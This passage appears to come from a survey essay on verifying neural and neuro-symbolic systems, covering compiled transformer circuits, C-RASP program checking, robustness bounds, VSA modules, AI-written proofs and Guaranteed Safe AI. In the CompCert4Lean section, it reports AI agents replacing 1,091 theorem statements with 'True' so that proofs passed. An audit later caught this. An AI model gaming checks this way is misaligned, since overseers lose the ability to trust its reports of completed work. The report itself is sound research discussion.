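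Suppose a program should report what fraction of the letters so far are *x*. Tracr gives each of the program's variables its own entries in the residual stream. A layer of neurons writes 1 into one entry if the current letter is *x*, and 0 otherwise. An attention head then attends equally to every position so far, averages that entry across them and writes the result into another entry. For the text "axbx", the results are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Because every weight has a known purpose, researchers can use the networks Tracr produces to test whether interpretability methods find the right explanation.

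*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes code that can, in principle, compile any Turing machine into a transformer, up to a chosen length of computation. The tests used small random machines.

Tracr's networks are toys that have no other abilities, and they lack some features of real language models, such as normalisation, which rescales each activation vector by a factor the compiler can't know in advance. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) stores a reference value beside each number. Normalisation multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Sah's compiler uses this to add arithmetic circuits to ready-made language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, without training.

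The circuit calculates the ratio only approximately, but an error below one half doesn't affect whether it carries a digit, because that depends only on whether a whole number has reached a threshold such as 10. Sah proves that the error stays below 0.15 in 32-bit arithmetic, for numbers up to 81. In the 16-bit format that language models often use, the proved limit is 1.43, which is too large to guarantee the carry. On 1,200 six-digit problems in that format, one model scored 99.17% and the other 100%. Both scored 100% when the circuit ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

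An AI agent can now do the compiling. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) gave Claude Code access to the weights of two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The agent added neurons and attention heads, nearly all behind gates that stay at exactly zero unless the prompt fits a certain template. It wrote circuits for multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits, although it could run the models only on numbers of up to six digits. In the final test, the circuits made no errors at the lengths the original models couldn't handle. Fine-tuning on the same budget reached at most 2.1% accuracy.

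Circuits for six reasoning tasks raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult test questions, from 19.95 to 41.05. The 7-billion-parameter version of the same model scores about 35. The circuits did not change the model's predictions on a million tokens of unrelated text.

None of this comes with a proof, and the addition circuits have a known weakness. They track carries over a limited number of columns, so a run of five to eight columns that each add up to 9 can make them fail. Such runs are rare in random numbers. The 3,000 problems used to test each circuit should contain fewer than one on average, and all ten circuits scored 100%. But a user could easily enter 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,445, which has nine such columns in a row.

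Putting a program in the weights may also be unnecessary. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier models wrote the weights of small networks that play a game, and every model's ordinary programs scored higher than its networks. A language model can call an ordinary program instead, and that program is easier to verify. But Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) point out in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that the result then depends on which tool the model chooses and how it uses the output.

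Compiling the program into the weights doesn't solve this problem. The gate still has to recognise the right prompts, and the accuracy of one of Rivadeneira Quintero's circuits fell to 76.8% when the prompts were reworded. The model also has to set up the calculation correctly. On GSM-HARD, a set of word problems with large numbers, Rivadeneira Quintero found that even a perfect calculator for addition and subtraction would raise Qwen2.5-1.5B's score only from 23.5% to 28.25%.

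### Networks that learn a checkable program

Compilation requires a person or an AI to write the program. Training can find a program instead, if the network's design forces it to learn a readable one. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 method that trains a modified transformer and then automatically converts it into a Python program.

Once there is a program, other software may be able to prove things about it. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, work with C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting. For example, four rules can recognise balanced brackets:

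- *L* is the number of opening brackets so far.
- *R* is the number of closing brackets so far.
- *V* is true if *L* < *R*.
- *D* is true if *V* has never been true and *L* = *R*.

The text is balanced if *D* is true at the end. In "[]][", the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, but *V* is true at the third bracket, so the program correctly rejects it.

Jiang and colleagues learn C-RASP programs from examples by making random changes and mostly keeping those that help. They then translate each program into Lustre, a language for embedded controllers that already has good verification tools. These tools can prove, for instance, that two programs accept the same texts, however long the texts are. Learning and checking together took at most 300 seconds for each benchmark. However, some questions about C-RASP programs are undecidable, so a checker can't always give an answer. Nobody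 can yet translate an ordinary trained transformer into C-RASP, so the proofs apply to the learned program and not to a transformer.

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) prove results about the trained network itself. Their networks answer questions about families and graphs, such as whether a person has a father or whether one point is within six steps of another. Each network has up to 12 hidden neurons and some fixed operations, such as taking the maximum over a point's neighbours. Training determines the connections and weights.

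To find out what a network has learned, their software calculates bounds on its output for every logical case. One network's output for the father question was between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. A positive output means yes, so the network follows the correct rule exactly. The result holds for families of any size because a maximum doesn't depend on how many people are in the list. The network's counts have an upper limit, so it treats all counts above it the same, and a finite number of cases covers every graph. A second check proves that the extracted rule is equivalent to the intended one.

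This worked in 74 of 100 attempts on the ten main tasks and 22 of 40 on four auxiliary ones. Verified networks can also become parts of later ones. For example, the network for six steps combined two earlier networks, one for two steps and one for four.

The proofs also revealed mistakes that testing had missed. Two networks that counted a point's outgoing connections made no errors in validation or testing. But both had learned a rule that also required at least one non-red point in the graph, so they would have failed on any graph whose points were all red.

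Hara and Watanabe's checker already has the correct rule, though, so training finds only a new implementation of it. In a smaller experiment, they gave the checker only some of the properties the rule should have, and it accepted all 20 networks, 12 of which were wrong. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so they don't yet cover rounding errors on a graphics processor.

### Carrying bounds from pixels to an answer

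In both of those projects, the input already consists of symbols. When the input is an image, the proof has to cover both the network that reads the image and the rules that use the network's output. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) do this for systems that reason with probabilities in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*.

In their driving example, one network estimates the probability of a red light and of a car in front, and another chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. Braking always satisfies this rule, and accelerating satisfies it only if neither is present. The probability of following the rule is therefore

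*p* = brake + accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car)

Suppose each pixel of an image can change by up to *ε*. We can find the effect on *p* in three steps, with made-up numbers:

1. Bound propagation gives a range for each network's raw scores. The score for a red light might be between 2.2 and 3.9.
2. Converting the scores to probabilities gives 0.90 to 0.98 for a red light. Suppose the other ranges are 0.10 to 0.30 for a car in front, 0.80 to 0.95 for braking, and 0.05 to 0.20 for accelerating.
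3. The lowest possible value of *p* is 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.70, or about 0.801. The highest is 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.968.

Since *p* is always above 0.5, no allowed change to the image makes the system break the rule. The bounds are slightly loose because braking and accelerating can't both have their lowest probability at once. The exact range is 0.803 to 0.955.

Finding the exact range can require checking every combination of the probabilities' highest and lowest values, and the number of combinations doubles with each added probability. Manginas and colleagues avoid this by treating the networks and the formula as one large network, which a standard verifier can handle because the formula contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications.

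The two methods were compared on sums of handwritten digits, read by a network with 98% accuracy. With changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, the faster method proved 90.6% of two-digit sums and 76.7% of five-digit sums robust. The exact method proved only slightly more of the five-digit sums robust, 78.3%. With changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, it didn't finish any five-digit sums in 72 hours.

For driving, Manginas and colleagues used dashcam images of 240 by 320 pixels and two six-layer networks. Each check took about 0.09 seconds.

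| Largest change to each pixel | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual in such networks, 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record. So although the method scales to realistic images, it gives these networks almost no useful protection. Training the networks to be easier to verify would help.

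The formula also has a more basic gap, because it relies on the first network's estimate of whether there is a red light. If that network misses a red light and the other network accelerates, *p* is close to 1 and the system has followed its rule. The proof shows only that the two networks agree with each other, so they could still be wrong about the road.

A complete proof also has to cover the program around the network. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, proposes languages in which developers can write such a program together with its proof. The proof has three parts:

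- The network has some mathematical property.
- Any network with this property solves the real problem correctly, once the program has converted real quantities into the network's inputs and its outputs back again.
- Any correct solution makes the whole program safe.

In Komendantskaya's example, a car follows another that moves at constant speed. If the closing speed is *v* and the brakes can slow the car at a rate *B*, the car needs a distance of *v*²/2*B* to avoid a collision. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. In the first part of the proof, a verifier shows that the network brakes at a rate of at least *B* whenever the gap is larger than *v*²/2*B*. The second part deals with the scaling of the inputs and outputs, and the third uses the laws of motion to show that the gap never reaches zero.

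This network, like the small control networks in the 2026 competition, has so few inputs that the proof can cover the whole range of input values. But the proof assumes that the gap and speed are measured accurately, and a trained network that estimates them from a camera image might not be accurate enough.

The separate parts also need tools that work together. Komendantskaya describes Vehicle, a language that sends the first part to a neural network verifier and the third to a general proof assistant. In 2025 it supported only one verifier and one proof assistant. Since verifiers can have bugs, another project built a small checker for one verifier's proofs and proved the checker correct. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) puts networks, checks on their bounds and theorems about them into a single proof assistant, Lean.

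### Vector symbolic modules in trained networks

A vector symbolic architecture (VSA) can also link perception to rules. IBM researchers did this in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022). A trained vision network turns each panel of the puzzle into a VSA vector, and fixed operations then find the rule and predict the missing panel.

The vectors can represent uncertainty as well as symbols. In the residue code described earlier, the number *x* is a vector *z<sup>x</sup>*, and multiplying two codes adds their numbers. Suppose the vision network thinks one panel has 1 object with probability 0.9 or 2 objects with probability 0.1, and another panel certainly has 3. If the rule is addition, a single multiplication covers both possibilities:

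(0.9*z*<sup>1</sup> + 0.1*z*<sup>2</sup>) ⊙ *z*<sup>3</sup> = 0.9*z*<sup>4</sup> + 0.1*z*<sup>5</sup>

An ordinary program would go through every pair of values separately. IBM Research's *Neuro-Vector-Symbolic Architecture* reports reasoning about a hundred times faster than the symbolic reasoning in comparable systems. Accuracy was 87.7% on RAVEN, a standard set of visual reasoning puzzles, and 88.1% on a revised version. The paper also reports that people can trace results back to their causes. This helps explain the mistakes, but about one answer in eight is still wrong.

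At the University of Waterloo, a student of Eliasmith's connected a VSA to a language model. Dhanraj (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, used Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and arithmetic questions about two three-digit numbers. The system has several steps:

1. A trained linear map turns the last token's activations at layer 17 into a VSA vector of 2,048 numbers, which holds the type of problem and each digit bound to its position.
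2. Unbinding recovers the problem type and the digits.
3. If the problem type closely matches a known one, an ordinary Python function calculates the answer. Otherwise, the language model continues as usual.
4. A second trained map turns the answer back into activations, and the system averages these with the original ones.

| Problem | Llama alone | Llama with step-by-step reasoning | With the VSA module |
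|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (last three digits) | 1.1% | 25.3% | 95.6% |
| Greatest common divisor | 62.6% | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| Bitwise exclusive-or | 6.7% | 1.1% | 99.4% |
| Square of one number, modulo the other | 7.0% | 32.7% | 58.9% |
| Addition (not in the training data) | 100% | 78.8% | 98.2% |

The Python functions are exact, so every error comes from the trained parts or the connections to them. We can estimate where the errors occur as we did for the ten objects. The first map misread 0.49% of ones digits, 1.2% of tens digits and 0.57% of hundreds digits. For two numbers, these rates add up to about 4.5%, so Python should receive the right numbers at least 95.5% of the time, even if the errors aren't independent. Python also received the right problem type every time on the kinds of problem used in training. But the average score on those problems was only 90.4%, so about half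 or more of the errors seem to occur after Python has found the answer. As with Scrivens's safety instruction, the language model doesn't always use a correct result.

A later version reads the activations of every token instead of only the last. With less training data and more varied wording, it averaged 93.1%, compared with 53.6% for the original design.

Dhanraj also gave the language model VSA descriptions of photographs and asked it whether the photographs contained certain objects. It answered 92% of the questions correctly, counting an answer as correct if it matched a separate vision network's list of objects. If that network missed a tree, "no" counted as correct. This is a sensible way to test the VSA module, but it leaves out the perception errors that would affect a real user.

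### Trained models that write proofs

All of these systems still run a trained network when in use. Developers can instead use a powerful model only to write an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets its specification. A simple checker then tests each step of the proof. Nobody has to trust the model or understand how it works, because a wrong proof fails the check.

This now works for large programs. CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions, with a proof that the translated program does only what the original allows. The first version took about three person-years. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to move the current version, about 149,000 lines of code and proof, from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean. The agents worked in parallel under one expert and completed all 4,908 proofs in about six weeks. Only three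 of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction.

Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the compiler without breaking its main theorem. After 24 hours, programs compiled by the Lean version ran 11.7% faster than those compiled by the original CompCert, and the theorem still held. Another November 2026 report, *AlphaProof Code* from Google DeepMind and Google, describes verifying the security of the messaging app Signal at the level of machine code.

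The checker can't verify whether a theorem states what people wanted to prove. In the first version of CompCert4Lean, the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with the word "True". Lean immediately accepts a proof of "True", so the code compiled without errors. An audit of the statements against the originals found the problem, and Wang and colleagues went through 11 broad rounds of review before relying on the statements. They also tested the new compiler against the old one on more than 18,000 programs, and the two produced identical code at every stage compared.

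The guarantee covers only the steps after the C program is parsed and before the final instructions are assembled, and it also relies on Lean being correct. But within those limits, it is a worst-case guarantee for a large and useful program, regardless of how the AI agents produced that program.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from software to AI systems that act in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose authors include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their proposal has three components:

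- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The proof can be about probabilities, for example showing that the chance of harm is below one in a million. Powerful AI could help build the world model and find the proof, as the agents did for CompCert.

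A compiler is an easy case because its world model consists of the exact definitions of C and the processor's instructions. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the threats people worry about most are different, because a proof is about symbols and nobody has a model of biology or human society detailed enough to prove that an action in the real world is safe. Even with a good model, he argues, people couldn't measure the current state of the world precisely enough to use it.

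Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that its proponents don't claim absolute certainty about the world. She also argued that a world model doesn't have to be complete, since it can cover a limited application and allow for what people don't know.

A more cautious model can extend a guarantee to more conditions, but not to all of them. For example, a proof that one car follows another safely might assume that it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If rain reduces that rate to 3, the car needs about 17 metres to stop instead of 10, and the proof no longer applies. If the model allowed any rate from 3 to 8, the proof would hold in the rain without anyone measuring the road, but the car would have to keep a longer distance even when the road was dry. On ice, with a rate of 1, the car would need 50 metres, and the guarantee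 would fail again.

This makes the proposal plausible for machines with well-understood physics. It seems much less plausible for an AI system that talks to people, because a useful range of human reactions would be hard to define, and a range wide enough to be safe might rule out nearly everything the system could say.

Even for machines, the world model needs accurate information about what is happening. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a related design for vehicles and drones. A trained controller normally operates the machine, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when a monitor detects danger. Engineers then don't need to prove anything about the trained controller. But the monitor still has to detect the danger, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors inevitably carry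 over into the symbols it uses.
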